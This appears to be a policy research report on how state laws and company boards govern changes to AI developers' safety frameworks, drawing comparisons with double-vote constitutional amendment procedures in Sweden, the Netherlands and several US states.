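Two New York bills would limit this freedom or check how companies use it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced one in May (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the state's AI office to adopt minimum standards by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The other New York State Senate bill would require large developers to hire a third party each year to assess whether they had followed their frameworks. The minimum standards would matter more when a company loosens its framework, because an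 audit compares the company's conduct with whatever text it has adopted.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for legal compliance and kept their voluntary policy separate. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover that law and other regulatory requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, covering both SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

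This division could leave the most ambitious promises outside the disclosure rules. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, a developer could drop a voluntary promise to pause without having to publish a justification. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The voluntary policy seems to fit California's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", but the law requires each developer to publish "a" framework, and Anthropic had already designated another document for that purpose. Whether the law covered the change made little practical difference in this case, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day it took effect.

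Anthropic said SB 53 ensures that companies can't "quietly" abandon their transparency practices as models improve or competition grows. This is true of the practices the law requires, such as publishing a framework and a report on each new model. But a company could drop a particular safeguard and say nothing about it for 30 days, or for longer if the safeguard appeared only in a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements still gives some protection, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that had stopped following its voluntary policy could not safely claim to be following it.

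Neither company promised advance notice of changes when it announced its compliance document. OpenAI said its document covers framework updates and that it would revise the document as models, tests and legal requirements changed. Developers that have not yet written one can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It includes an assessment at least once a year, updates when material changes could undermine the framework or the company's adherence to it, and a changelog.

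### Enforcement and the threat of federal pre-emption

Of the three state rules on changed frameworks, only California's is in force so far. From January 2027, California officials must publish annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but the law does not require them to list framework changes or late justifications, so the public will have to check companies' websites for those. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. California's bill included annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them before it passed.

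New York has begun hiring people to enforce its law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment in September. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the oversight office has opened registration for large developers. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit in Brussels. Staffing matters most in Brussels because the EU relies on the regulator, rather than the public, to read the full text of a changed framework.

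Federal law could override the state deadlines. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar.

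Illinois also allows a federal standard to replace its rules without pre-emption. California and New York let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules on reporting safety incidents. Illinois lets them use one to comply with the whole Act, if the state's emergency management agency has approved it. The federal standard must have equivalent rules on incident reports and independent audits, and must aim to reduce the same risks in a substantially equivalent way. But the Act does not specifically require it to include a deadline for disclosing framework changes. Anthropic's outline for a federal law, which would require developers to publish a framework, does not include such a deadline.

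## How do Sweden and the Netherlands make constitutional changes pass twice, and does it slow them?

Sweden and the Netherlands both require parliament to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. This slows amendments by a few months to several years, but the wait alone rarely stops one. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, almost always passes the same text again after the election. The Dutch parliament has rejected several well-known amendments at the second vote, mainly because that vote requires a two-thirds majority and the first does not.

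### The Swedish procedure

A proposal to amend any of Sweden's four constitutional laws must normally reach the Riksdag at least nine months before an election. If more than half of those voting approve it, it becomes *vilande*, or pending. After the election, the new Riksdag must approve it again by the same majority. According to 2020 års grundlagskommitté's *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023), the report of a cross-party inquiry, the new Riksdag has to accept or reject the whole text without changing it. It must also decide before the next regular election.

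Because a pending proposal cannot be changed, members who find a flaw during the wait have to adopt a corrected version as a new pending proposal and wait for another election. The Riksdag also may not keep two incompatible proposals pending at once. It used to do so, but the drafters of the present constitution objected that voters could not tell which version the Riksdag preferred.

The same drafters, whose constitution took effect in 1975, gave two reasons for keeping the double vote. It offered some guarantee that a stable majority of voters supported a fundamental change, and the time it took prevented hasty changes, such as ones forced on Sweden from outside. A minister had made a similar argument in 1954, when he said that strict amendment rules helped the government and the Riksdag refuse a foreign power's demands. The drafters also rejected a faster procedure for wartime, because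 a country that could amend its constitution quickly might give in to threats. Elster's examples of passion and temptation do not quite cover this use of delay to resist outside pressure. An AI developer under pressure from an investor or a large customer could likewise reply that it has no power to drop a safeguard this month.

In 1980, the Riksdag began requiring constitutional proposals to be submitted at least ten months before an election, because important ones had often arrived at the end of the last session. It cut the period to nine months in 1989 because ministries had to finish their drafts in the busiest part of the autumn. A late proposal can still go to a first vote, but the second vote must then wait until after the following election, normally another four years.

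The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can waive the nine-month requirement if five sixths of its members agree, which currently means 15 of 17. It has done so only twice, for legislation on the church in 1982 and on child pornography in 1994. The Riksdag later rejected a pending text on child pornography and replaced it with a different one, so the second waiver seems to have gained little.

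A minority can also force a referendum. At least 35 of the Riksdag's 349 members must request it within 15 days of the first vote, and at least 117 must then vote for it. The referendum takes place on election day and can reject the proposal but not adopt it. The proposal fails if "no" votes outnumber "yes" votes and exceed half of all valid votes in the parliamentary election. Otherwise, the new Riksdag votes on it as usual.

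Sweden has never held such a referendum, but the threat of one has stopped a planned change. After the 1982 election, the centre-right parties announced that they would demand a referendum if the government proposed letting some foreign residents vote in parliamentary elections. The government dropped the plan before there was a text to vote on.

A Swedish government could shorten the wait between the two votes by calling an early election, since the constitution does not require the intervening election to be a regular one. No government has done this to speed up an amendment, and the last early election was in 1958.

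### The Swedish record since 1975

The Riksdag passed 89 laws amending the constitution between 1975 and the inquiry's report in 2023, nearly two a year. It passed them in batches after elections, and some changed only wording. As far as 2020 års grundlagskommitté could find, the Riksdag had never voted down an amendment that its Committee on the Constitution supported, at either the first or the second vote. It had rejected pending amendments on the advice of the Committee on the Constitution, for example on child pornography and, in the 2017/18 session, on the media laws, but in both cases it adopted a replacement at the same time.

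Most amendments also had far more support than they needed. Nearly half passed by acclamation both times, without a recorded vote. The inquiry counted 44 recorded votes on changes to the Instrument of Government, the main constitutional law, and in 40 of them at least three quarters of those voting were in favor. But one amendment passed even though fewer than half of all members voted for it on either occasion, because the rule counted only those who voted.

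The second vote may still have an effect despite this record. A government that knows it may lose the next election has a reason to seek the opposition's agreement before the first vote, and proposals without that agreement may never appear, as in 1982. But the parties might have sought broad agreement on constitutional questions anyway, and the voting figures can't separate the two explanations.

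Judging by when the Riksdag recorded votes, opposition faded between the first and second decisions at least as often as it appeared. For six amendments to the Instrument of Government, the Riksdag recorded a vote the first time but passed the text by acclamation the second time. For five others, it recorded a vote only the second time. For the Freedom of the Press Act, the numbers were eight and four. A recorded vote shows that somebody objected, but not how many did.

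Sweden's 2022 election replaced a Social Democratic government with one led by the centre-right Moderates. The new Riksdag still completed amendments begun under the old government, including one allowing limits on the freedom of association of terrorist groups and one on foreign espionage. Both took effect on 1 January 2023. An intervening election can change who governs without changing an amendment's outcome if the main parties on both sides support the text.

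### The amendments pending over the 2026 election

Seven sets of amendments were pending when Swedes voted in September 2026, according to the parliament's guide (Riksdagen, 2026). The Riksdag approved three of them on 4 November (Karpmyr, 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*). It voted on several more a week later and passed them all (Johansson, 2026, *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*), though how long the amendments had waited varied widely.

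| Amendment | First vote | Final vote | Time between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to dismiss the parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | 4 November 2026 | About 3 years 5 months |
| Holocaust denial becomes an offence in constitutionally protected media | May 2024 | 4 November 2026 | About 2 years 6 months |
| Stricter amendment rule and more independent courts | 1 October 2025 | 4 November 2026 | 13 months |
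| Right to abortion; new limits on citizenship and association | 20 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Less than 6 months |

The length of the wait depended on the electoral calendar, not on how much scrutiny the amendment needed. The ombudsman rule had the longest wait, while the Riksdag completed a package affecting three basic rights in under six months. A government that plans ahead can time an amendment to keep the wait short.

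The last package combined several changes in one text. It added a right to abortion, but it also let lawmakers remove citizenship from some dual nationals and restrict associations involved in serious organised crime. Members who liked one part and disliked another could not vote on them separately at the final vote. The package passed by 292 votes to 51, with the Left Party and the Greens against, according to the Committee on the Constitution's report *En grundlagsskyddad aborträtt samt utökade möjligheter att begränsa föreningsfriheten*. Anthropic's rewrites have similarly mixed loosenings with new safeguards, and a board holding a second vote on the whole document would also have to accept or reject them together.

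One of the 2026 amendments changed the rule for amending the constitution. From 1 April 2027, the first vote will need the support of more than half of all 349 members, not just of those voting, and the second will need two thirds of all members, or 233. Under the old rule, a narrow majority that survived one election could have rewritten the constitution alone. Konstitutionsutskottet's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* reports that the government thought the old procedure had worked well, but with help from the parties' habit of seeking broad agreement. The government warned that support for democracy and the rule of law could come under pressure in Sweden, as it had in other countries.

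The nationalist Sweden Democrats had asked for a milder version and voted against the final text. According to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), five other parties cast 243 votes for it, more than the 233 that the new rule itself would have required. A future Riksdag that wants to return to simple majorities will also need 233 votes.

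Sweden took almost seven years to make this change, counting from when it appointed the inquiry in February 2020. Its procedure delays amendments that strengthen protections as much as those that weaken them. A rule covering only amendments that weaken protections would not delay the others, though a package like the one on abortion and citizenship would be hard to classify.

### The Dutch procedure and its failures

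Article 137 of the Dutch constitution requires two readings of any constitutional amendment. In the first, both chambers pass, by simple majority, a bill stating that parliament will consider a particular amendment. Voters then elect a new House of Representatives, the lower chamber. In the second reading, each chamber must approve the same text by two thirds of the votes cast.

The first reading settles the text, and the election lets voters replace the people who will decide on it. The higher threshold is meant to ensure that support extends beyond the governing coalition. But provincial councillors elect the Dutch Senate on a different timetable, so the election between the readings does not renew that chamber, where two of the best-known failures happened.

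The first became known as the Night of Wiegel. In May 1999 the Senate held its second reading of a proposal for a corrective referendum, which would have let citizens overturn laws passed by parliament. The proposal needed the votes of 50 of the 75 senators and got 49. Hans Wiegel, a senator from the VVD, a liberal coalition party, voted against it. The smaller coalition party D66 had made the referendum one of its main demands, and the cabinet offered its resignation. The coalition parties reconciled within weeks and settled for a temporary law on non-binding referendums.

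The second failure concerned mayors, whom the constitution required the Crown to appoint. An amendment would have removed that requirement so that an ordinary law could introduce elections. A cabinet that included the Labour Party had proposed it, but Labour was in opposition by the time the amendment reached its second reading in the Senate. In March 2005 the Labour senators, led by Ed van Thijn, voted it down because they objected to the new government's plans for directly elected mayors. Thom de Graaf, the minister responsible, resigned.

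The wait between readings mattered more for the amendment on mayors than for the one on referendums. During the wait, senators learned how the government intended to use the freedom the mayoral amendment would create, and some withdrew their support. A notice period could bring out similar information if an AI developer had to explain which model it planned to release under a looser rule. The referendum amendment failed in 1999 because of the higher Dutch threshold. It had the support of 65% of the Senate, which would easily have been enough under the Swedish rule of the time.

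Both amendments later returned to parliament. The Senate approved much the same amendment on mayors in 2018, thirteen years after rejecting it. The corrective referendum failed again at second reading in 2022, this time in the House of Representatives, where a majority supported it but fell short of two thirds. Less divisive amendments pass. In January 2023, for example, the Senate completed the passage of one that added disability and sexual orientation to the constitution's ban on discrimination.

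### Do voters notice?

An intervening election is supposed to let voters judge the amendment. To help them, the Riksdag decided in 1976 to publish information on pending amendments before every election. It published the 2026 notice, *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), on 16 June, about three months before the election. The notice explained each proposal in a few sentences and described the two parliamentary votes as meant to protect democracy and allow time for reflection.

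There is little sign that the pending amendments became an important issue in that election. One of them gave the government new powers to make rules during serious peacetime crises, which critics feared a future government might abuse. In September the Pirate Party, which has no seats in the Riksdag, published a long analysis calling this the most fundamental shift of power among the amendments and pointing out that, in some circumstances, the government could issue such rules before the Riksdag had authorised it to (Piratpartiet, 2026). The analysis shows that somebody outside parliament read the text closely during the wait, but not that many voters did. The new Riksdag passed the amendment despite the criticism.

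Swedish voters would find it hard to use the election to stop an amendment. They choose a party for its whole programme, and when the largest parties on both sides support an amendment, changing the government does not defeat it. Dutch voters have the same difficulty, since governments normally time the procedure so that a regular election falls between the readings. Sweden can hold a separate referendum on the amendment, but only if a third of the Riksdag votes for one.

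The government implicitly accepted part of this criticism when it proposed the stricter amendment rule. The old nine-month period began when a proposal reached the chamber, so the first vote could come much closer to the election. From 2027, a proposal must normally reach the chamber at least ten months before election day and have its first vote at least four months before election day. The government argued that members might alter the proposal before the first vote, and that voters needed time to study the final text and see which parties had supported it. The Riksdag held its first vote on the abortion and citizenship package 116 days before the election of 13 September, about a week after the new deadline would have passed.

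The election therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the parties behave. It sets a date that the majority can't easily move, and it leaves the parties unsure who will control the second vote. Both give the majority a reason to bargain with its opponents, even if few voters know that an amendment is pending.

### Do strict rules lead to fewer amendments?

Sweden and the Netherlands alone can't show whether formal rules affect how often constitutions change, so political scientists have compared many countries. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued that existing measures of amendment difficulty were unreliable. They then compared formal rules with "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution, as predictors of how often constitutions are amended. Surveys of these attitudes don't go back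 far enough, so they measured amendment culture by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than the formal rule did.

If this is right, Sweden's habit of broad agreement matters more than the double vote, and a delay rule might achieve little at a company where people see the framework as something to rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. But the measure may not separate culture from rules. A country can carry its old amendment procedure over into a new constitution, so a low amendment rate in the past may reflect the same strict rule.

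*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the measure gives the United States a fossilised amendment culture because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state legislature, so the absence of amendments may reflect that rule more than American attitudes.

Tsebelis (2022) replied in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that formal rules matter and that earlier studies had used the wrong variables and methods. He built a new index of rigidity for 94 democracies based on veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. According to the textbook site PoliSciData, his main point is that loose rules are necessary for significant amendments but do not guarantee them. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have few significant amendments, while countries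 with loose rules may have many or few, depending on whether anyone wants them. A method that only compares averages can miss this pattern. Tsebelis used a statistical model that allows the spread to vary, and it fitted better when he considered more substantial amendments. The difference between substantial and minor amendments matters in Sweden, where a simple count gives a correction of wording the same weight as a new right.

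The two studies disagree about what to measure as well as about the answer. Ginsburg and Melton asked which factor better predicts how often a constitution changes. A rule could be the weaker predictor and still prevent some important changes, and that effect is more relevant to anyone designing a delay rule. In *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, Mussel connects rules with politics by counting how many parties must agree to reach the voting threshold in the actual party system. Under Sweden's new rule, for instance, the Social Democrats hold 99 seats and need only 18 more members to block an amendment. A party with 233 seats could meet the same threshold without support from any other party.

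All five Nordic countries normally require an election before a constitutional amendment can take effect, though Finland, like Belgium, allows some exceptions. This makes them roughly comparable, but they differ greatly in how often they amend their constitutions. According to 2020 års grundlagskommitté, Norway has issued about 150 decrees amending its 1814 constitution, and Iceland has amended its 1944 constitution seven times. Denmark has not changed its constitution since adopting it in 1953.

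Denmark and Sweden both require two identical decisions with an election in between, so the wait can't explain the difference between them. Attitudes may explain some of it, but Denmark also adds two demanding requirements, while Swedish members have only had to wait for an election that was coming anyway. Denmark's parliament must dissolve immediately after the first vote, so members who want an amendment have to risk their seats. After the second vote, the amendment needs a majority in a referendum, and that majority must include at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote.

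## What happens to amendments between first and second passage in US states?

In US states that require two successive legislatures to pass a constitutional amendment, about a third of the amendments that pass once never pass a second time. The failure rate is much higher when control of the legislature changes between the votes. Officials have also delayed some amendments for years by forgetting to publish them. In 2026, a court struck down a Virginia amendment whose first vote came four days before the election that was supposed to separate the two votes.

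### Which states vote twice

*Legislatively referred constitutional amendment, two-session requirements*, from the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia, lists thirteen states where an amendment may have to pass in two legislative sessions before voters decide on it. Nine always require two sessions. The other four require only one if the legislature meets extra conditions, usually a larger majority. In Connecticut, for example, an amendment goes straight to the voters if three quarters of each house approve it, but has to pass again after an election if it gets only a simple majority.

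Nine states always require the legislature to pass an amendment in two sessions. An election falls between those sessions in all nine, though in some only because each session lasts two years. Hawaii and New Jersey require two sessions only in some cases, and do not require an election between them.

Delaware comes closest to the Swedish procedure. Two successive legislatures must each pass an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and it then takes effect without a popular vote. Ballotpedia notes that South Carolina, unusually, holds the popular vote between the two legislative votes. Lawmakers there can therefore refuse an amendment that voters have already approved.

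### How often the second vote fails

Ballotpedia counted 132 amendments that state legislatures passed from 2010 to 2024 and had to pass again in a later session. Legislatures passed 85 of them again and either rejected the other 47 or never held a second vote on them.

| State | Can one session be enough? | Passed once | Passed twice | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No | 34 | 17 | 50% |
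| Pennsylvania | Yes | 20 | 7 | 65% |
| Virginia | No | 19 | 13 | 32% |
| New York | No | 17 | 16 | 6% |
| Wisconsin | No | 15 | 12 | 20% |
| Iowa | No | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Tennessee | No | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Connecticut | Yes | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Indiana | No | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| New Jersey | Yes | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Vermont | No | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Massachusetts | No | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Hawaii | Yes | 0 | 0 | – |
| All | | 132 | 85 | 36% |

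Party control of the legislature changed between the sessions for 21 of the 132 amendments, and 17 of those failed. Of the other 111, 30 (27%) failed. In Wisconsin, for instance, Democrats passed three amendments in the 2009–10 session, and the Republicans who won the next election never brought them to a vote. Two of the four amendments that survived a change of control gave tax exemptions to veterans, which neither party had much reason to oppose.

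An intervening election seems to be a real obstacle to a change that only one party wants, but a small one to a change that both support, as in Sweden.

The count probably overstates how many serious changes the second vote stopped, because lawmakers can please supporters by passing an amendment once and then letting it lapse without a second vote. The count doesn't distinguish amendments that lawmakers voted down from those they ignored, or show whether lawmakers had changed their minds, run out of time or never intended to finish.

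Some of the failures were also temporary. Virginia amendments on same-sex marriage and on voting rights for people with felony convictions passed the first time in 2021 but failed in 2022, after control of the legislature became divided. Lawmakers restarted the process, and voters approved amendments on both subjects in November 2026, according to Henrico Citizen's *Virginians protect gay marriage, voting rights and reproductive rights in state Constitution*.

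### Nevada's ranked-choice measure

Nevada has a separate rule for amendments that citizens propose by petition. Voters must approve the same text at two successive general elections, which take place in even-numbered years. One of the two is therefore always a presidential election and the other a midterm, when fewer people vote.

Nevada's Question 3 would have replaced party primaries with a single open primary, with the top five candidates advancing to a general election in which voters ranked them. In November 2022 the measure won by 524,868 votes to 466,635, or 52.9%, which would have changed the state's constitution if Nevada had required only one vote. Two years later it lost by 747,719 to 664,011, with 47.0% in favour, according to the certified results in Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 3, Top-Five Ranked-Choice Voting Initiative (2024)*.

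Higher turnout could explain part of the reversal. About 420,000 more people voted on the question in 2024 than in 2022, an increase of 42%. If everyone who voted in 2022 had returned and voted the same way, the additional voters would have had to oppose the measure by two to one, making them very different from the 2022 electorate that approved it. If the additional voters had instead split as the 2022 voters did, a net 83,000 people, or about 6% of those who voted in 2024, would have had to switch from yes to no. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but Ballotpedia found no 2024 polls on the measure that might narrow the range.

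Campaign spending is a less likely explanation, at least in the usual sense, because the side with more money won the first time and lost the second. Supporters raised $22.9 million in 2022 and opponents $2.4 million. In 2024 the figures were $29.0 million and $3.3 million, so supporters had roughly a nine-to-one advantage both times. (Ballotpedia also gives lower totals for 2022, but they make the advantage larger.)

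The money may even have hurt the measure. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* describes how opponents of similar proposals in 2024 argued against them by pointing to the millions of dollars behind them. In Nevada, more than 80% of the donations on this and another ballot question came from "dark money" groups, which can hide their donors, according to The Nevada Independent's *Dark money dominated donations to Nevada's ranked-choice voting, abortion ballot questions*. Both major parties also opposed Question 3, arguing that it would confuse voters. In KUNR's *Sondra Cosgrove on why Question 3 failed* (2024), Cosgrove, a prominent supporter, agreed that the ranked-choice part had made the measure fail, but not that it was too confusing.

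Nevada voters' opinions on the ranked-choice measure were not firm to begin with. In July 2022 one polling firm found the measure 15 points ahead, then four points behind in a second poll later that month. The second poll covered only likely voters and worded the question differently, but people with settled views would not have moved so far. Voters in Colorado, Idaho and Oregon also rejected ranked-choice measures in 2024, which suggests that national arguments had some influence in Nevada too, though none of those states had a 2022 vote on the idea for comparison.

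The delay gave opponents a second campaign and put the question to a larger electorate, so a narrow majority at a midterm was not enough. The wait itself probably persuaded nobody. A measure with 65% support in 2022 would probably have survived the same six-point loss.

### Missed notices in Pennsylvania and Iowa

Nevadans had two years to think about Question 3 because they knew it would be on the ballot again. Some state constitutions try to make sure voters know about a pending amendment by requiring its publication. In Pennsylvania, the head of the Department of State must publish a proposed amendment in at least two newspapers in every county during the three months before the next general election, and must publish notices again after the second passage.

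In August 2018, a Pennsylvania grand jury reported credible allegations of child sexual abuse against more than 300 Catholic priests. Most of the cases were too old to prosecute, so the grand jury recommended giving victims two years to sue even if the normal time limit had passed. The legislature first passed a constitutional amendment to allow this in November 2019. According to Spotlight PA (2021), the legislature was on track to pass the amendment again in early 2021, in time for a popular vote that May. But on 1 February, the Pennsylvania Department of State announced that it had never published the amendment's text.

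The governor ordered an investigation. Its report, the Pennsylvania Office of State Inspector General's *Department of State's Failure to Meet its Constitutional Mandate* (2021), found no evidence of sabotage after 22 interviews and a search of nine officials' email. The department had relied on one office to tell its executives when an amendment passed, and the process broke down there. No executive was in charge of amendments, and the department had no written instructions for tracking them.

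The consequences were severe because Pennsylvania does not allow late publication. The Pennsylvania Code describes a failure to advertise as "fatal to the amendment process". In 1992 the state's supreme court ruled that such a defect could not be corrected afterwards, in a case where only six of 118 newspapers met the deadline. The legislature had to start again, so voters could not decide before 2023. An emergency procedure might have been quicker, but the Senate declined to use it. Its majority leader, Kim Ward, argued in part that the emergency procedure would still not vet the matter properly with the public.

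Voters had still not voted on the amendment by late 2026. The legislature repeated the first passage in its 2021–22 session, but Democrats then won the House, and the divided legislature did not complete the second passage. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) attributes the years of failure to the original error, well-funded lobbying and partisan fighting. Senate Republicans have tried to tie the amendment to another that would require voters to show identification at every election. The House passed its latest version in June 2026, but the Senate did not. If the next legislature starts over in 2027, the public could vote in 2029 at the earliest, eight years after the ballot that the amendment missed.

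Iowa's mistake had smaller consequences. In January 2019, the secretary of state, Paul Pate, acknowledged that his office had not published a gun-rights amendment that lawmakers had passed the year before. Lawmakers restarted the process, and voters approved the amendment in 2022 instead of 2020. Republicans controlled Iowa's legislature throughout, so the restart only delayed the amendment by one election cycle, whereas the restart in Pennsylvania left time for the political situation to change.

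The missing newspaper notices probably left few Pennsylvanians unaware of the proposal, which followed one of the most widely reported investigations in the state's history. Under a more forgiving rule, courts could have considered whether the failure had done any harm. But they would then have to guess what the public already knew, and officials would have less reason to publish on time. Under the strict rule, however, an official who dislikes an amendment could block it by not publishing the notices. That would be less of a problem if an AI developer had to restart its notice period after failing to publish a proposed loosening of its safety commitments, because the developer would be delaying its own plans.

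### Virginia's four days

Virginia's legislature voted twice, as required, but held the first vote just before the election that had to come between them. Democrats wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts before the November 2026 elections, in response to other states that had redrawn theirs outside the usual ten-year cycle. They first had to suspend a part of the constitution that gives the task to a bipartisan commission. Because Virginia elects its House of Delegates in odd-numbered years, if the first vote had come after the November 2025 election, the second could not have taken place until 2028.

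Democrats introduced the amendment on 27 October 2025, according to WHRO (2026). The legislature passed it on 31 October, four days before Election Day. But early voting had begun on 19 September, and more than 1.3 million people, about 40% of the election's voters, had already voted. The new legislature passed the amendment again in its 2026 session.

Virginia's constitution requires the second vote to come after "the next general election" of the House of Delegates. In January 2026, a trial judge ruled that the first vote had come during the 2025 election instead of before it, according to *McDougle v. Nardo*, Levitt's (2026) history of the case. The Supreme Court of Virginia still let a referendum go ahead, because its precedents allow courts to review the procedure only after the public has voted. On 21 April, voters approved the amendment by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393. On 8 May, the court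 ruled 4–3 that the amendment was void.

The state had argued that "election" meant Election Day alone. Kelsey (2026), writing for the majority in *Scott v. McDougle*, replied that this reading would have let the legislature hold its first vote just one day before Election Day. Kelsey reasoned that the intervening election was meant to let people choose delegates who would support or defeat the amendment, and that 1.3 million voters had lost that chance. Voters had decided 63 amendments since Virginia adopted its present constitution in 1971, and the state could not name one that had first passed after voting began.

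In dissent, Chief Justice Powell pointed out that one Virginia statute defines a general election as one held "on" a particular Tuesday in November, and another describes early voting as taking place "prior to" the election. The constitution also excuses voters from attending court as jurors or witnesses during an election, so Powell argued that if elections lasted 45 days, Virginia's courts would struggle to hold trials for at least 90 days a year.

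The dissent has a strong case on the wording, but its reading would turn the intervening election into a formality. Even under the majority's reading, a legislature can hold its first vote the day before early voting opens, leaving the first voters no time to study the text. Sweden's new rule addresses this more directly by requiring the first vote at least four months before election day.

Virginia had a similar protection until 1971. Its constitution required the state to publish an amendment three months before the intervening election, but lawmakers removed the requirement because they were unsure what counted as publication. A statute still required court clerks to post the text at courthouses three months before the election, which was impossible for an amendment passed four days before. The trial judge treated the missing notice as another reason to strike the amendment down. The Supreme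 Court did not decide that point, and the legislature has since repealed the statute. A notice requirement does little to constrain a majority that can repeal it, and the same is true of Anthropic's notice clause, which the board can rewrite.

The ruling is final, since the US Supreme Court refused to restore the new map (PBS, *Supreme Court rejects bid to restore Virginia congressional map favoring Democrats*). *Supreme Court of Virginia Voids April 21 Redistricting Referendum* (Virginia Department of Elections, 2026) confirmed that the old districts would remain for the 2026 elections. The new map would probably have given Democrats ten of Virginia's eleven seats instead of six. The attempt to shorten the wait failed by one judge's vote, after 3.1 million people had taken part in the voided referendum. Opponents had asked the Virginia court to rule before the referendum, but the state had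 insisted that the court wait.

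## What could stand in for the election inside a company?

A company that adopted double passage would need a substitute for the election that falls between the two votes. Anthropic has the closest one, because an outside trust chooses most of its board and could confirm or replace those directors between the votes. A second vote by the same directors would mostly repeat the first decision, as would a shareholder vote at a company its founders control.

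### What an election adds to a wait

To match an intervening election, a substitute inside a company should meet three conditions. The members of the deciding body should face a new selection, people outside that body should make the selection, and those people should know about the pending change when they choose.

Virginia's redistricting amendment didn't meet the last condition for anyone who voted early, and the Dutch Senate doesn't meet the first. Swedish voters seem to pay little attention to pending amendments, so a company could match a real election without informing its voters very well. But its management would need to have some of the uncertainty a Swedish government has about who will control the second vote.

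### A second board vote after the annual election

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Delaware law puts the board in charge of managing a company and lets a court order an annual meeting if 13 months have passed without one. A board could promise in its safety framework that no loosening would take effect until the directors elected at the next annual meeting had also approved it. The time between the two votes would range from a few days to about a year.

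Management would control the length of that gap by choosing when to hold the first vote. Delaware companies must give shareholders 10 to 60 days' notice of a meeting, and many shareholders vote well before the meeting. A board that approved a loosening four days before it would repeat what Virginia's legislature did. The company could prevent this by requiring the first vote to take place before notice goes out.

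A longer gap would still bring few new directors. Most company elections have only as many candidates as seats, and at several AI developers a handful of people control the result. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do together at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic completed its stock market flotation on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). But according to its registration document, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which fills the board seats the trust does not. Two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, proposes changes to the framework.

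Some companies stagger their boards, so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. In a 2002 study of hostile takeover bids, Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found that an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, and that no bidder won control through two successive elections. At a developer with such a board, about two thirds of the directors would not face an election between the two votes. But staggering would also protect directors who refused to loosen a rule when investors wanted them to.

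New directors may also come to agree with the old ones. In September 2010, shareholders of Airgas, an American gas supplier with a staggered board, elected three directors nominated by a hostile bidder, Air Products. They also voted to move the next annual meeting forward to January, which would have let the bidder win a majority after four months instead of a year. Delaware's Supreme Court struck that down because it cut the other directors' terms short. The wait hardly mattered, though, because the three new directors soon joined the rest of the board in rejecting the bid as too low, after seeing the company's finances and hearing from its advisers. New directors at an AI developer would similarly depend on management for most of what they knew about a model.

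### Directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), let it choose one of five directors at first, then two, and then three. Since February 2026 it has had the right to choose four of seven, though one of those four seats requires additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

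The trustees sit outside Anthropic's board, but a majority of them appoints each new trustee, after giving advance notice to a committee of the board. The notice lets directors lobby against a candidate, though apparently not veto one. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Four of the five positions were filled at the time of the flotation, two of them by recent arrivals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026 and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

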